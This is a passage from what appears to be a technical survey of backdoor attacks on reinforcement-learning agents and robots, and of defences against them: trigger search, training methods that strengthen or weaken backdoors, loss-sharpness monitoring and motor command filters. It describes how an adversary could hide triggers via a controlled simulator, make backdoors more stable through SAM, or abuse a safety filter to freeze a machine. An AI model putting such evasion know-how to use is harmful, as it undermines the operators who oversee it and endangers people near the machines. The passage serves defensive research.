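These backdoors made the agent fail quickly, whereas an action-level backdoor may force a command that reduces the reward only slightly. Chen and colleagues let the defender replace the reward with another sign of harm, such as a fall. A tester worried about a particular action a† could instead search for triggers that bring the agent's action close to it.

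The search can still miss a rare trigger. Chen and colleagues suggest repeating it with different random seeds, which helps if the misses are due to chance, but not if the search never tries the right kind of trigger, such as a foam cross in front of a camera.

Plan2Cleanse also depends on a trustworthy simulator, although it needs no clean data. An adversary who controls the simulator could replace the target action with a harmless one during the search, as Daze does during training, so that the trigger appears to do no harm.

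Speed is also a constraint. Each replanned action in the Humanoid game takes about 2,000 simulated steps, so a robot that acts ten times a second would need to simulate 20,000 steps per second. The wireless network needed only 50 steps per decision, which took 26 milliseconds.

### Training methods that weaken or strengthen backdoors

Some common training methods meant to keep a network able to learn also affect backdoors. *Angel or Demon* tests seven of these methods, alone and in combination, across 14,664 cases. The effects were small when the attack began at the start of training and larger when an adversary planted the backdoor in a finished agent.

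In fully trained agents, weight clipping, which limits the size of the network's parameters, reduced attack success by an average of 17% but also reduced benign performance by 20%. Spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input, reduced attack success by 12%. Neither is a sufficient defence by itself.

On three robot tasks, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) raised the success of backdoor attacks from 17.8% to 32.6%. SAM looks for parameters that still work well after small changes, which seems to make the backdoor more stable too. One combination of SAM with two other methods raised attack success to 41.8% and benign performance from 0.745 to 0.915. An operator who chose training methods by benign performance alone would have favoured this combination despite its higher attack success.

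*Angel or Demon* suggests monitoring the sharpness of the training loss, meaning how quickly it rises when the parameters change. Backdoor attacks made sharpness vary over a range about seven times as wide as in normal training. But normal sharpness differs between tasks, and other causes of unusual sharpness are poorly understood. SAM also flattens the loss, so this signal could disappear in agents whose backdoors SAM has strengthened.

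### Restricting the commands themselves

A command filter checks each command just before it reaches the motors and replaces any that fall outside a safe set. It applies the same check whether a dangerous command came from a false observation, an altered message or a backdoor.

For the two-wheeled robot near a staircase, the filter has to account for the motors' lag. At its full speed of half a metre per second, with a motor time constant of 0.15 seconds, the robot coasts 7.5 centimetres after a command to stop. It can travel another 2.5 centimetres in the 0.05 seconds between commands. The filter must therefore command a stop while the edge is still more than 10 centimetres away, with a further margin for slipping wheels and sensor errors.

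The filter has to come after the last point where the adversary can change the command. It also needs its own way of detecting the edge, because if it uses the same camera image as the policy, one false image can cause errors in both.

The safe set must exclude the whole target set, including nearby actions that may be more harmful than the target. This is feasible when the target is driving over an edge, but harder when it is a command that is useful in some situations and harmful in others. For example, a sharp turn may be necessary to avoid an obstacle, so a filter that always forbids sharp turns could cause a collision.

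Commands inside the safe set can still be harmful. Han and colleagues' patch made a robot arm freeze, and most filters would treat standing still as safe. An adversary could even use the filter to freeze a machine, by repeatedly making the policy output dangerous commands so that the filter keeps stopping it.

A filter can also make some interior targets easier to hit exactly. Suppose it limits each wheel to 0.3 when people are nearby, and the policy's output has a mean of (0.5, 0.5) and a standard deviation of 0.3 per wheel. The policy has zero probability of outputting exactly (0.3, 0.3), but the filter lowers every higher value to 0.3, so the motors receive exactly (0.3, 0.3) on about 56% of steps. The operator should therefore test the commands at the edge of the safe set as possible targets.
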